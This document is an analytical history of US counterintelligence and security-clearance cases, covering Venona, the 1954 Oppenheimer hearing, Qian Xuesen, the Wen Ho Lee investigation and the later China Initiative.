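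Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet agent, learned even more. As Britain's liaison officer in Washington from the fall of 1949, he regularly received translations and analyses. He knew by late September that investigators had identified CHARLES as Fuchs. In October Moscow began warning American agents who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to flee through Mexico. The KGB did not get Fuchs out. It had much the same problem as the FBI, because acting on Philby's information could have exposed him.

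Even so, the Soviets could not take back cables that the Army had already copied, so Gardner could keep reading more of them although Weisband and Philby could warn people.

Benson and Warner call it "not illogical" that officials were still keeping Venona secret when the FBI questioned Hall in 1951, since the Korean War was under way and they did not want to give up any advantage in codebreaking. Officials also still trusted Philby and could not be sure how much Weisband had reported. But after York's accusation, they had good reason to think that Moscow knew about the program. A trial would have shown the Soviets which messages the Americans had read, but little else that was new.

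Secrecy worked much better against people in Washington. The Army's chief of staff, Omar Bradley, apparently decided not to tell President Truman about Venona because the White House leaked. Truman received some of its findings in FBI reports, but he didn't know where they came from and he distrusted Hoover. He continued to dismiss public accusations of espionage as a Republican "red herring." Senator Joseph McCarthy could mix true accusations with false ones, and the public had no good way to tell them apart.

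### Detection through defectors

Counterintelligence officers could also learn about spies from defectors. On September 5, 1945, Igor Gouzenko, a GRU code clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, left with secret papers and asked the Canadians for protection. He brought no codebooks or one-time pads, so he did not directly help the codebreakers. But his papers included GRU messages about its sources, among them the British physicist Alan Nunn May, who had worked at the atomic laboratory in Montreal.

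The papers also described a plan for Nunn May to meet a Soviet officer outside the British Museum in London. British officers watched the place in October, but nobody came. The Soviets had probably canceled the meeting because Philby had seen the reports on Gouzenko and warned Moscow. Investigators waited until February 1946 to question Nunn May, who confessed and was sentenced to ten years in prison.

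Gouzenko's evidence was much easier to use openly than Venona's. The Soviets knew at once that he had defected and could work out what he had taken, so the Canadians gave away little by revealing it. He testified in public, and Canada published an official report on the affair in July 1946.

The papers mattered as much as the man who brought them. Elizabeth Bentley, an American courier who went to the FBI that fall, named dozens of people but had no documents. The Soviets soon took precautions, and the FBI did not catch any of the suspects passing secrets. Her information did not lead directly to any espionage prosecutions, although Venona later confirmed most of it.

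A government also can't choose or predict when a defector will arrive or what he will know, but American counterintelligence came to depend on defectors. Venona produced fewer new identifications in the 1950s, and by the end of the decade the most important leads came from volunteers.

Neither method caught the Los Alamos spies before the public knew about the bomb. Of the four men below, only Fuchs still worked on atomic weapons when officials identified him. The FBI began to learn about Koval's and Seborer's spying in the 1950s, after both had left the United States, and kept its findings secret. The starting dates for both men are approximate.

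| Spy | First espionage on the bomb | Official identification | Public exposure | Years from first espionage to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | 1941 | 1949 | 1950 | 9 |
| Theodore Hall | 1944 | 1949–1950 | 1995 | 51 |
| George Koval | About 1944 | 1950s | 2007 | About 63 |
| Oscar Seborer | About 1944 | 1950s | 2019 | About 75 |

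## The 1954 Oppenheimer hearing and the revocation of clearances

The Atomic Energy Commission needed much less evidence to revoke a security clearance than prosecutors would have needed to convict Theodore Hall. In 1954 it revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance, although no investigator had shown that he gave away a secret.

### How the government took a clearance away

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the Commission to judge people by their "character, associations, and loyalty," so from the beginning it could deny clearance to someone who had done nothing disloyal.

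The general rules for federal employees then became stricter. President Truman's loyalty order of 1947 required reasonable grounds to believe that a person was disloyal, and in 1951 he lowered this to a reasonable doubt about loyalty. Under President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450, of April 27, 1953, even a loyal person could lose a job if employing him was not "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security." Officials no longer had to find wrongdoing, because an old friendship could raise enough doubt.

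The Commission's general manager began a case by suspending the person's clearance and sending him a list of allegations. The person had thirty days to answer and request a hearing before a three-member Personnel Security Board, where he could have lawyers and call witnesses. The board sent its recommendation to the general manager. If the recommendation went against him, the person could ask a second board to review it. The general manager then made his own recommendation to the five commissioners, who decided the case.

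The government did not have to prove its allegations, because the hearing was not a trial. Kenneth Nichols, the Atomic Energy Commission's general manager, wrote in the *Letter Outlining Charges Against Robert Oppenheimer* (1953) that the allegations raised questions about Oppenheimer "until disproved."

### William Borden's letter

By 1953 Oppenheimer was only a consultant to the Commission. His term as chairman of the General Advisory Committee, its panel of scientific advisers, had ended, and his contract and clearance would run out at the end of June 1954.

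Oppenheimer had a powerful enemy in Lewis Strauss, whom Eisenhower made chairman of the Commission in mid-1953. In 1949 Oppenheimer had publicly ridiculed Strauss's worries about exporting radioactive isotopes, and the two had disagreed over the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon than the bombs of 1945. Strauss told Eisenhower that he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the program, according to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online history of the case that is very critical of Strauss.

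On November 7, 1953, William Borden wrote to J. Edgar Hoover at the FBI. Until that spring Borden had run the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the program for Congress. He concluded that "more probably than not" Oppenheimer was a Soviet agent (Borden, 1953, *William Borden Letter to J. Edgar Hoover Regarding Oppenheimer*). He cited Oppenheimer's payments to the Communist Party until 1942, his Communist relatives and friends, his false statements to security officers, and his advice against the hydrogen bomb and other projects.

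Borden offered no evidence that Oppenheimer had passed information to anyone. He reasoned that a Communist in Oppenheimer's position at Berkeley would have spied, and treated Oppenheimer's later advice as further evidence that he had. He also cited Klaus Fuchs's statement that the Soviets had an agent at Berkeley, but many other people worked there.

The FBI found that Borden's letter distorted many of the facts, though it still considered Oppenheimer a serious security threat. A security official at the Commission called the letter "a rehash of old stuff." Frank Cotter, who worked for the Joint Committee, disputed many of Borden's points and concluded that Oppenheimer was not a spy, according to the historian Gregg Herken's *Notes for Chapter Sixteen* of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*.

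But the letter arrived at a bad time. Fuchs's arrest had made Americans fear spies among the atomic scientists, and on November 6 Eisenhower's attorney general had accused Truman of knowingly protecting a spy in the Treasury. Eisenhower's staff worried that Senator Joseph McCarthy would attack the President next. On December 3, a day after learning of the letter, Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secrets.

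On December 21 Strauss and Nichols showed Oppenheimer the charges, hoping he would resign, and gave him less than a day to decide. He refused, because resigning would mean agreeing that he was unfit to serve. Nichols formally suspended his clearance on December 23.

### Old ties and the hydrogen bomb

Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist ties before and during the war. His wife, his brother and his former fiancée had belonged to the party, and he had reportedly given it $150 a month until April 1942. He had admitted many of these ties, though he always denied having been a member. In *Robert Oppenheimer's Letter Replying to Charges Against Him* (1954), he argued that nobody could fairly understand such items outside "the context of my life and my work."

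The last charge, unlike the others, concerned Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, weeks after Washington learned of the first Soviet atomic test, the General Advisory Committee recommended against a crash program to build the weapon. Truman approved the project in January 1950. Nichols accused Oppenheimer of continuing to oppose it after that, persuading other scientists not to join, and slowing the work. On April 7, 1954, before this accusation became public, Eisenhower told reporters that there had been no delay.

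### The Chevalier incident

The most serious charge concerned Haakon Chevalier, a professor of French at Berkeley and a close friend of Oppenheimer's. In late 1942 or early 1943, an official at the Soviet consulate in San Francisco asked an engineer named George Eltenton to get information about the atomic work at Berkeley. Chevalier sounded out Oppenheimer at Eltenton's request, and Oppenheimer flatly refused.

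Oppenheimer did not report the approach for about eight months. In August 1943 he volunteered an account to Colonel Boris Pash of Army intelligence, but he said there had been three approaches and would not name the go-between. He named Chevalier only in December, when General Groves ordered him to. In 1946 he told the FBI that Chevalier had approached him alone and that he had made up the rest.

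At the hearing, Oppenheimer said again that he had lied to Pash to protect Chevalier. The Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, asked whether he had told Pash "a whole fabrication and tissue of lies," and Oppenheimer agreed.

Nichols doubted this explanation, because the 1943 story of three approaches made Chevalier look like part of a spy ring. He thought that story was probably true and the later one false. He also noted that Oppenheimer gave the FBI the later story shortly after learning what Chevalier had told the bureau.

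Oppenheimer may have been protecting his brother, Frank. In the notes to chapter seventeen of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, Herken refers to a story about Frank's involvement that the Army's John Lansdale told the FBI in December 1943. Protecting Frank would be an easier motive to understand, but it would also mean Oppenheimer was still hiding something in 1954.

### A hearing on unequal terms

The hearing ran from April 12 to May 6, 1954. The board members were Gordon Gray, a university president and former secretary of the Army; Thomas Morgan, a businessman; and Ward Evans, a chemist. They heard forty witnesses, and the transcript was about 3,000 pages long.

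The commissioners later called it "a just hearing," pointing out that Oppenheimer had four lawyers and could cross-examine every witness. But *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* documents several ways in which Strauss and Robb tilted it:

- **Surveillance.** At Strauss's request, the FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers, beginning on the day he first saw the charges. In the first half of 1954 an FBI liaison officer carried at least 273 wiretap reports to Strauss or Robb. Strauss later wrote to the officer that this had let the Commission know Oppenheimer's moves in advance.
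- **Secret files.** The board read about as many pages of files as there were of testimony, including FBI reports that the defense never saw. Nichols refused the defense's requests for documents, and Robb then had some of them declassified on the spot to surprise witnesses with them.
- **Briefing the board.** Strauss chose the board's members. They spent the week before the hearing studying the files with Robb, without the defense.

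Robb received his clearance in eight days, while Oppenheimer's lead lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, did not get one in time. Garrison was partly responsible, since he decided in February not to apply and changed his mind only in late March. Even with a clearance, he would not have been entitled to see the FBI's reports.

The surprise documents damaged Oppenheimer's credibility. Robb could ask him about conversations from eleven years earlier while holding a record of them that Oppenheimer had not seen. Some of the contradictions that followed may have been lies, but others were probably ordinary lapses of memory.

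Gordon Dean, a former chairman of the Commission, and Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, testified to Oppenheimer's loyalty. The New York Review of Books calls Edward Teller, the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, the most devastating witness against him. Teller did not accuse Oppenheimer of disloyalty, but said he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in the hands of someone he understood better. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Borden also testified, but Gray said the board had no evidence that Oppenheimer had acted as a spy.

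### Two votes and several different reasons

The board voted two to one on May 27 to recommend against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, and the Commission agreed on June 29 by four votes to one. The officials who opposed him disagreed about the reasons.

| Official | Restore the clearance? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gray and Morgan, for the board | No | Loyal and discreet, but too close to Chevalier, open to influence, not candid enough and "disturbing" on the hydrogen bomb |
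| Evans, for the board | Yes | The Commission had cleared him in 1947 knowing most of the same facts |
| Nichols, general manager | No | Past Communist ties, false statements and obstruction of security officers |
| Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell, commissioners | No | "Fundamental defects" of character, and continuing ties to Communists |
| Murray, commissioner | No | Disloyalty |
| Smyth, commissioner | Yes | No sign that he had ever revealed a secret or would do so |

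Gray and Morgan found that Oppenheimer had not openly opposed the hydrogen bomb after Truman's decision. But they thought the project would have moved faster with his enthusiastic support, and that his lack of enthusiasm had affected the country's security "whatever the motivation." They seem to have been uneasy about their conclusion. Time's *A Matter of Character* quotes them as saying that, under less rigid rules, they could have recommended simply not using Oppenheimer as a consultant. Evans wrote that refusing to clear him would be "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country."

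The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) stated that neither it nor the board had attached importance to Oppenheimer's opinions on the hydrogen bomb. This claim is hard to reconcile with what Gray and Morgan wrote. Scientists had protested against punishing an adviser for his advice, and Nichols had already changed the argument, using the hydrogen bomb dispute only as evidence of whether Oppenheimer told the truth.

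This change was also unfair to the defense. Oppenheimer had waived the second review and asked the commissioners to decide at once. Nichols (1954), the general manager, had told him on May 28 that he would make his own recommendation. But Nichols never showed it to the defense, so its final brief answered the board's reasons instead of his.

Thomas Murray went further than anyone else by finding Oppenheimer disloyal, which the board had expressly denied. In a separate opinion that the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) published with its decision, he called the meaning of loyalty the "primary issue" and defined loyalty by the demands of the Cold War crisis.

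The commissioners were also under pressure from Congress. The Federation of American Scientists (1954) reported that Sterling Cole, the Joint Committee's chairman, had said the committee might hold hearings if they cleared Oppenheimer, but not if they upheld the board.

### Was the decision justified?

The best argument for revocation starts from Oppenheimer's own admissions. He ran the most secret laboratory in the country, learned of a Soviet attempt to get information from it, and lied about the attempt to Pash, the officer responsible for catching spies. He conceded under oath that refusing to name Chevalier had impeded the investigation. The commissioners pointed out that he had committed a crime whichever version was true, either by lying to Pash in 1943 or by lying under oath in 1954. They also thought he had treated himself as an exception to the rules. He had seen Chevalier in Paris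 as recently as December 1953. Even Groves, who had ordered his clearance in 1943, testified that he would not clear him in 1954.

The commissioners' five other examples of false or misleading statements were much weaker. In one, Oppenheimer called his committee's 1949 advice on the hydrogen bomb "surprisingly unanimous," although the chemist Glenn Seaborg, who was absent, had written to him that he couldn't rule out going ahead. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Smyth (1954) replied that the eight members present had been unanimous and that Oppenheimer had left Seaborg's letter in the Commission's own files. Leaving it there suggests that he wasn't trying to suppress it. Smyth also traced two of the other contradictions to a garbled transcript.

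Smyth called the Chevalier lie "inexcusable." But it was eleven years old, and Oppenheimer had done nothing similar since. Officials had also known about it since 1946, when Oppenheimer admitted it to the FBI. The Commission cleared him in 1947, when Strauss was already a member. Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, wrote at the time that he had confidence in Oppenheimer's "character and loyalty to the United States" (Brotherhood of the Bomb, *Notes for Chapter Ten*).

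The commissioners answered that no board had ever weighed the allegations on sworn testimony, and that the hearing had brought out new information. Some details were new, including the visit to Paris, but their strongest point, the lie to Pash, was already known.

Smyth and the majority also disagreed about what a clearance is for. Smyth held that character and associations matter only if they make a leak more likely, and he relied heavily on Oppenheimer's clean record. A clean record is limited evidence, because Fuchs had one too. But MI5 had watched Fuchs only briefly, while American agents had followed Oppenheimer, read his letters and listened to his calls for much of eleven years.

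The majority could reasonably have refused a new applicant in 1954 for lying about an espionage approach. The case against Oppenheimer was much weaker, since the Commission had already accepted the risk and he had kept its secrets. Revocation also added almost nothing to the country's security, because the clearance was about to expire anyway. In March Garrison had proposed that the Commission restore it and not consult Oppenheimer before it expired, but Strauss and Nichols refused.

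### The 2022 order

On December 16, 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department now handles these clearances, vacated the 1954 decision. She found that the Commission "failed to follow its own rules" and that these failures were material to the fairness of the proceeding.

Granholm removed the official finding against Oppenheimer but did not rule on whether he should have had a clearance. He had died in 1967, so her order had no effect on his access. The order also does not resolve the Chevalier incident, since a fair hearing would still have had to consider the lie he admitted telling.

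### The cost to scientific advice

Garrison warned the Commission that scientists could not safely advise a government that might later judge their enthusiasm for its programs. The council of the American Physical Society, then led by Hans Bethe, was "deeply perturbed" that the board had rejected Oppenheimer while attesting to his loyalty and discretion. It objected only to the principle and took no position on whether he met the rules for a clearance. One chapter of the Federation of American Scientists worried whether enough physicists would still be willing to work for the government.

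The government lost Oppenheimer's advice and Harold Green, the Commission lawyer who had drafted the charges. Green asked to leave the case in February 1954 and resigned after the decision. The other evidence is mostly predictions that worried scientists made at the time, and it doesn't show how many people turned down government work or kept their doubts to themselves. Unspoken doubts are especially hard to measure because an adviser who decides not to object leaves no record.

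Strauss may also have discouraged people from testifying. Gray had assured witnesses more than thirty times that the Commission would not take the initiative in releasing their testimony. In June the Commission published the entire 992-page transcript without asking them.

### Qian Xuesen

The harm was more direct in Qian Xuesen's case. Born in Shanghai in 1911, he came to the United States in 1935, became a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He worked on secret military projects during World War II.

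In June 1950 the government revoked Qian's clearance because the FBI believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. He denied it, and no public evidence shows that he spied. Unable to continue much of his research, he decided to return to China. Officials then seized his papers, detained him for about two weeks and began proceedings to deport him. But they kept him from leaving for five years, so that what he knew would become outdated. In September 1955 they let him go, during talks with China over Americans it was holding.

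In China, Qian became the first director of the Fifth Academy, the defense ministry's missile research organization. In 1966 China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead. China would probably have had such weapons eventually without him, since others also built the program and the Soviet Union supplied missiles and training in the late 1950s. But he brought years of experience in running rocket research, which few others in the country had.

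If the government really suspected Qian of lying about party membership, it had some reason to keep him away from new secrets. It had much less reason for its separate decision to detain him and try to deport him, because he already knew a great deal and had been living in California with his family. Dan Kimball, the Navy's under secretary in 1950, argued against letting him leave and later called the affair the stupidest thing the country ever did.

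## The Wen Ho Lee investigation and the charge of ethnic profiling

In 1995, American officials began looking for whoever had given China secret details of a nuclear warhead. They focused on Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, but in 1999 investigators discovered that he had copied a large collection of weapons files onto portable tapes, a separate offense from the suspected leak they had spent years investigating.

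Lee was born in Taiwan in 1939, became an American citizen in 1974 and joined the laboratory in 1978. He worked in its X Division, which designs thermonuclear weapons, on some of the computer codes that the designers use.

In May 1999 Attorney General Janet Reno appointed Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor, to find out what had gone wrong. His team, the Attorney General's Review Team, conducted about 170 interviews and finished its report in May 2000. It found that the FBI had investigated Lee three times and that only the first investigation, from 1982 to 1984, was competent (*Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments*).

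### A document from China

In 1995 a Chinese national gave the CIA a cache of papers that included a 74-page Chinese government document dated 1988. The document contained dozens of facts about American warheads, including the W-88, which arms Trident II submarine missiles and was the most modern in the arsenal. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had directed the delivery, but American analysts agreed that the document contained real secrets.

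American scientists were already worried by China's rapid progress in warhead design, and it was easy to conclude that China had stolen the W-88 design and learned from it. The Senate Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) explains that if stolen secrets accounted for the progress, investigators should look for a source who had handed over a large part of the design. But if China had only picked up particular facts, they could have come from several people in different places.

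An Energy Department panel of weapons experts concluded in September 1995 that China had obtained a limited amount of classified information. Staff in the department's intelligence office then misrepresented this conclusion to the FBI. Censors removed the exact wording from the public version of Bellows's report, but he makes clear that the loss sounded larger than the panel had found, so fewer people seemed able to have caused it. Steven Aftergood's newsletter Secrecy News (2001) quotes Bellows's verdict that the result was "years investigating the wrong crime."

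### How seventy names became one

In September 1995 the Energy Department opened what it called an administrative inquiry, with one investigator and an agent lent by the FBI. Bellows argues in *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, a chapter of his report, that the FBI should have taken over at this point, since finding spies was its job. The FBI instead chose to wait for the department to name a suspect.

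Over eight months the two men made four trips between them and interviewed only three people apart from the laboratories' counterintelligence officers. They mostly read files. At Los Alamos they listed seventy employees who had traveled to China, then narrowed the list to those who also had access to W-88 information.

The investigators dropped other possible sources for poor reasons. A scientist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California misunderstood the investigator's question and gave a date that seemed to rule out the whole laboratory. The investigators never examined the Pantex plant in Texas or the department's headquarters, although both were on their initial list.

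In 1982 an FBI wiretap recorded Lee calling a Livermore scientist suspected of passing secrets to China. Lee offered to find out who had informed on the man, and later lied to the FBI about the call. He also admitted sending Taiwan's representatives documents that were unclassified but subject to export controls. The FBI closed its case on Lee in 1984, after giving him a polygraph test and using him to help investigate the other scientist.

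In 1994 a leading Chinese weapons scientist visited Los Alamos and greeted Lee as someone who had helped China. Lee had never reported knowing him, although the rules required it. The FBI opened a second investigation of Lee, then suspended it in November 1995 to wait for the results of an Energy Department inquiry. Lee's wife, Sylvia, who also worked at the laboratory, had hosted many Chinese delegations. But she had also assisted the FBI in the 1980s, and its Albuquerque office later cited the couple's activities on the government's behalf as one reason to doubt the Energy Department's conclusions.

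In early April 1996, the Energy Department's investigator still thought it premature to conclude that the Lees were guilty. After visiting Livermore, he believed that laboratory was clear, and by May 2 he was calling Lee the "most logical suspect." His office then edited his report and sent it to the FBI.

| | Version the investigator signed | Version the FBI received |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Pending | Closed |
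| Suspects | The Lees and one other person | The Lees |
| Other sites | Several still needed a review | No mention of further reviews |
| FBI agent's plan for a wider investigation | Partly included | Removed |

Both versions stated that the inquiry had not ruled out other employees, but the final one gave the FBI little reason to investigate them. The editors dropped the third suspect without new evidence, apparently to make the case against the Lees look stronger. The FBI agent whose plan they removed never saw the final text, although it carried his name.

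The report reached the FBI on May 28, 1996. Two days later the FBI opened a full investigation of only the Lees. Will Lueckenhoff, who later became a senior agent in the Albuquerque office, read the report and called it "a piece of junk." He thought there could easily be three hundred suspects. Bellows considered Lee a proper suspect, but wrote that the inquiry should have identified several people instead of narrowing to him.

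The Senate subcommittee blames the FBI more than the Energy Department, because the department's report contained enough qualifications to warn an attentive reader. Bellows's criticism of the department is still justified, since the FBI could not have known from the report what the editors had taken out, but the FBI could have called its own agent to ask.

### The lead the FBI neglected

The 1994 inquiry had started from an allegation, unrelated to the W-88 document, that Lee had helped Chinese scientists with codes and software. An obvious way to check the allegation was to look at his computer, but the FBI didn't do so until 1999.

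A monitoring system at Los Alamos had flagged Lee's unusually large file transfers in 1993. It flagged about 180 users a week, and laboratory staff did not follow up or tell counterintelligence officers. In November 1996 the FBI asked the laboratory about access to his computer. Lee had signed a form in April 1995 consenting to monitoring, but the laboratory's counterintelligence officer didn't find it, and the FBI's lawyers decided that a search would require a warrant. According to the Attorney General's Review Team, the FBI could have searched his files at any time from 1994 on.

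The FBI applied for surveillance in 1997 under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets a special court authorize secret monitoring of suspected foreign agents. The application first needed approval from a Justice Department office, which rejected it on August 12. The office's lawyers said the FBI had not shown that the Lees were the ones who had passed the W-88 information, or that they were currently spying. The FBI appealed to Attorney General Janet Reno, who asked an official with almost no experience of such applications to review it. He agreed with the lawyers, and nobody told Reno the result.

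Bellows and the subcommittee both concluded that the office had demanded too much proof. The FBI needed only probable cause to believe that Lee was a foreign agent, and officials could not recall the court ever refusing an application. But Bellows added that the application repeated the Energy Department's misrepresentations, so nobody who knew the truth could have submitted it to a court. The lawyers applied the wrong legal test, but they were right that the FBI had little evidence connecting Lee to the W-88.

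Lee kept his access to secrets throughout the investigation. At first the FBI wanted this, because removing him might have alerted him. On the day the lawyers refused the application, the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told the Energy Department that protecting the investigation was no longer a reason to leave Lee in place. He repeated this to the energy secretary in October. The department did nothing for over a year. Lee could still use a vault holding 50,000 classified documents, and laboratory staff had fitted his classified computer with a tape drive.

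The department finally acted in December 1998, when a congressional committee was about to report on Chinese espionage. It gave Lee a polygraph test on December 23 and suspended his access to X Division. The contractor's examiners reported that he had passed, and the FBI's Albuquerque office nearly closed the case. Later reviewers could not support the passing result, and two outside experts found the test inconclusive.

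Lee tried to get back into X Division at 9:36 that evening and again at 3:31 the next morning. Nobody was watching him. He later told investigators that the tapes had been in his office that day. By February 10 he had tried to return almost twenty times, succeeding on some of them, and had begun deleting files.

When the FBI questioned Lee again on March 7, 1999, an agent reminded him that the Rosenbergs had not cooperated and that the government had electrocuted them. Los Alamos fired Lee the next day. FBI Director Louis Freeh later called the agent's remark inappropriate.

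### What Lee copied

Two weeks after the firing, investigators found a notebook in Lee's old office listing the files he had moved. In 1993 and 1994 he had gathered 19 collections of files on the laboratory's classified network and transferred them to its open network, which was connected to the internet. He then copied 17 of them onto nine portable tapes. In 1997, while the FBI was investigating him, he copied a current weapons design code directly onto a tenth tape. The files totaled more than 800 megabytes, which the Senate Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight compares to over 400,000 pages.

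Seven of the tapes were missing. Lee said he had destroyed them, and no public evidence shows that anyone else ever had them. Investigators did not establish why he had made the tapes. They found letters on his computer seeking jobs overseas, so he may have wanted the files for his own career, but this is only a guess.

The value of the files is also uncertain. Stephen Younger, who ran the laboratory's nuclear weapons work, testified that in the wrong hands they could "change the global strategic balance." A technical expert had told the FBI in April 1999 that the files would not be enough to build or duplicate an American weapon, though they could save another country years of research. Even this more modest assessment describes a serious breach.

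Lee was therefore an insider who had mishandled some of the laboratory's most sensitive data, and the FBI's mistakes don't excuse that. On the public evidence, he was also a false positive in the W-88 case. People have treated each matter as proof of the other because the FBI found the tapes while investigating whether he gave China the warhead data. Nobody has shown that he did, and the copying doesn't show it either.

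### Fifty-nine counts and one plea

By June 1999 prosecutors had ruled out the most serious espionage charge. On December 10 they indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling classified information. The counts under the Atomic Energy Act required proof that he intended to injure the United States, and the local prosecutor had told Washington that nobody had ever brought such a case. Judge James Parker noted that the government had only circumstantial evidence of that intent.

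Parker nevertheless denied bail, mainly because of the missing tapes. Prosecutors had warned that foreign agents might snatch Lee, or that he could pass a signal in an innocent phrase such as "Uncle Wen says hello." Lee lived alone in a cell in the Santa Fe County jail. He could see his family for an hour a week with an FBI agent present. Guards shackled him whenever he left the cell, even for exercise until July 2000. The Attorney General did not formally authorize the special restrictions until Lee had been in jail for a month.

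The Justice Department replied that the jail ordinarily shackled segregated prisoners. It also produced a memorandum in which the jail's monitor reported that Lee had said he was being treated very well. But the department never convincingly explained why he needed such isolation. Prosecutors had known about the tapes since June at the latest, yet they left him free until December and never sought to monitor his communications. On the morning of the indictment, his lawyer offered to have him take a polygraph test about the tapes.

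On September 13, 2000, the government accepted a very similar offer. Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defense information, promised to explain what had happened to the tapes, and was released after 278 days in custody. Parker told him, "I believe you were terribly wronged by being held in custody pretrial." He apologized for having ordered the detention and said that the executive branch had led him astray.

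The subcommittee thought the plea was reasonable but asked whether the government had used harsh conditions to force a confession. The evidence doesn't settle that question, but it does show that prosecutors gained little from holding Lee in isolation for nine months, since they could probably have reached much the same plea deal on the first day.

Lee had also sued the government for leaking information about him to the press. He settled in June 2006 for about $1.6 million. The government paid $895,000 for legal costs and taxes. Five news organizations, which were not defendants, paid $750,000 so that their reporters would not have to name their sources.

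### Did ethnicity shape the inquiry?

Robert Vrooman, the former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, had told reporters by September 1999 that the government singled Lee out because he was Chinese American. Bellows rejected the charge in May 2000. That August, Vrooman and Charles Washington, a former counterintelligence official at the Energy Department, gave sworn statements for Lee's defense that Lee's ethnicity had shaped the inquiry. Bellows had already finished his report, so he couldn't respond to them. Lee's plea in September ended the case before any court had ruled on the profiling claim.

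*Lee Not Targeted Due to Race, According to Attorney General's Review* (Gehrke, 2001) reported, when the Justice Department was about to release parts of the report, that Notra Trulock, who had led the Energy Department's inquiry, was suing both men over their accusations. All three had something at stake. Trulock was defending his own work, and Vrooman had been responsible for counterintelligence at the laboratory where Lee made the tapes, so their documents and actions at the time are better evidence than their later statements.

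The most damaging document is the Energy Department's investigative plan of June 1995, which proposed to begin by identifying American citizens "of Chinese heritage" who had worked on the design, because China was thought to recruit ethnic Chinese. Bellows responds in *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry* that he found no sign anyone had carried out this step, and that experienced counterintelligence agents held the same view of China's methods.

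Bellows's best evidence is how the investigators compiled their lists. They selected people by access to W-88 information, travel to China and contact with Chinese visitors, and read the file of everyone who met those criteria. Of the twenty Livermore employees named in the final report, nine were born in the United States and eight in China, Taiwan or Hong Kong, including one whose parents were American diplomats.

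Lee also had a record that most of the others lacked, including the 1982 call and the unreported acquaintance. An official at Los Alamos told Bellows's team that he had mentioned only the Lees to the investigators and was probably responsible for Lee's name coming up. Censors removed the official's name, but Bellows calls the official's role ironic, which suggests that the official later alleged bias. If so, Secrecy News was wrong to suppose that Bellows had interviewed none of the people who alleged bias.

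This is good evidence that nobody searched only among Chinese Americans, but weaker evidence that ethnicity made no difference once Lee's name was on the list. When the FBI sought surveillance in 1997, it cited, among other things, China's practice of recruiting ethnic Chinese abroad and encouraging them to visit the "homeland." The Lees' vacation travel in China after two work trips became part of the case against them, and it would probably have looked more innocent if they had been of another background.

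Such reasoning is also statistically weak. Even if China recruited mostly ethnic Chinese, nearly all the Chinese Americans at the laboratories would be innocent, because spies are so rare. An investigator might be able to predict from ancestry whom China was likely to approach, but could infer very little about who had agreed to help.

The Senate subcommittee called the profiling claim unfounded and saw no evidence that ethnicity had influenced the prosecution or Lee's jail conditions. Bellows did not examine those decisions because his inquiry stopped in March 1999. Aftergood told Gehrke that racial prejudice "does not always leave telltale signs that can be documented." He is right, but this also makes the accusation hard to disprove. The record shows that Lee's conduct gave investigators real reasons to suspect him and that they treated his ethnicity as relevant. It can't show whether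 they would have looked harder at other people if he had been white.

### The reforms of 2000

Congress responded with the Counterintelligence Reform Act, which became law in December 2000. If the Justice Department refuses a surveillance application that the FBI's director has pressed in writing, the Attorney General must explain in writing why the evidence falls short and how to improve it. The FBI must also notify an agency's leaders in writing when it opens a full espionage investigation there, and assess how the agency's actions might affect the case. The Energy Department expanded its polygraph testing. The laboratories later lost storage media, which showed that they still had trouble keeping track of their data.

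These rules deal well with the confusion over Lee's access and the appeal that never got back to Reno. They do much less to prevent the initial error, because an agency can follow all of them and still send the FBI a report naming the wrong person.

### Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni

The FBI handled a later Los Alamos case differently, using an undercover agent. In 2008 the agent, posing as a Venezuelan official, approached Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, an Argentine-born physicist who had worked at the laboratory from 1979 to 1988. Mascheroni said he could help Venezuela build a nuclear bomb within ten years. In November 2008 he delivered a 132-page document on how to do it. He asked for nearly $800,000. He pleaded guilty in 2013 and was sentenced to five years in prison in 2015. His wife, who had also worked at the laboratory, received a year and a day.

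The FBI had tried a similar trick on Lee in August 1998, when an agent called him posing as a Chinese official. Lee agreed to meet him at a hotel, phoned back about ten minutes later to decline, and mentioned the laboratory's rule about reporting such meetings. He accepted a pager number and did not tell the laboratory about it. FBI headquarters treated the operation as a failure, but the Senate Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight thought his evasiveness added to the grounds for surveillance.

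Mascheroni's own words and documents proved the charged offense, so prosecutors did not have to argue from his background or travel. But the sting showed only what he would do when the FBI gave him the opportunity. The government did not claim that Venezuela had sought or received anything from him.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a program to prosecute economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. Prosecutors won some important cases, including the 2021 jury conviction of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, for plotting to steal aviation technology. But they also charged many academics with failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions, a much less serious matter than spying. Several of these cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021,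 and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022.

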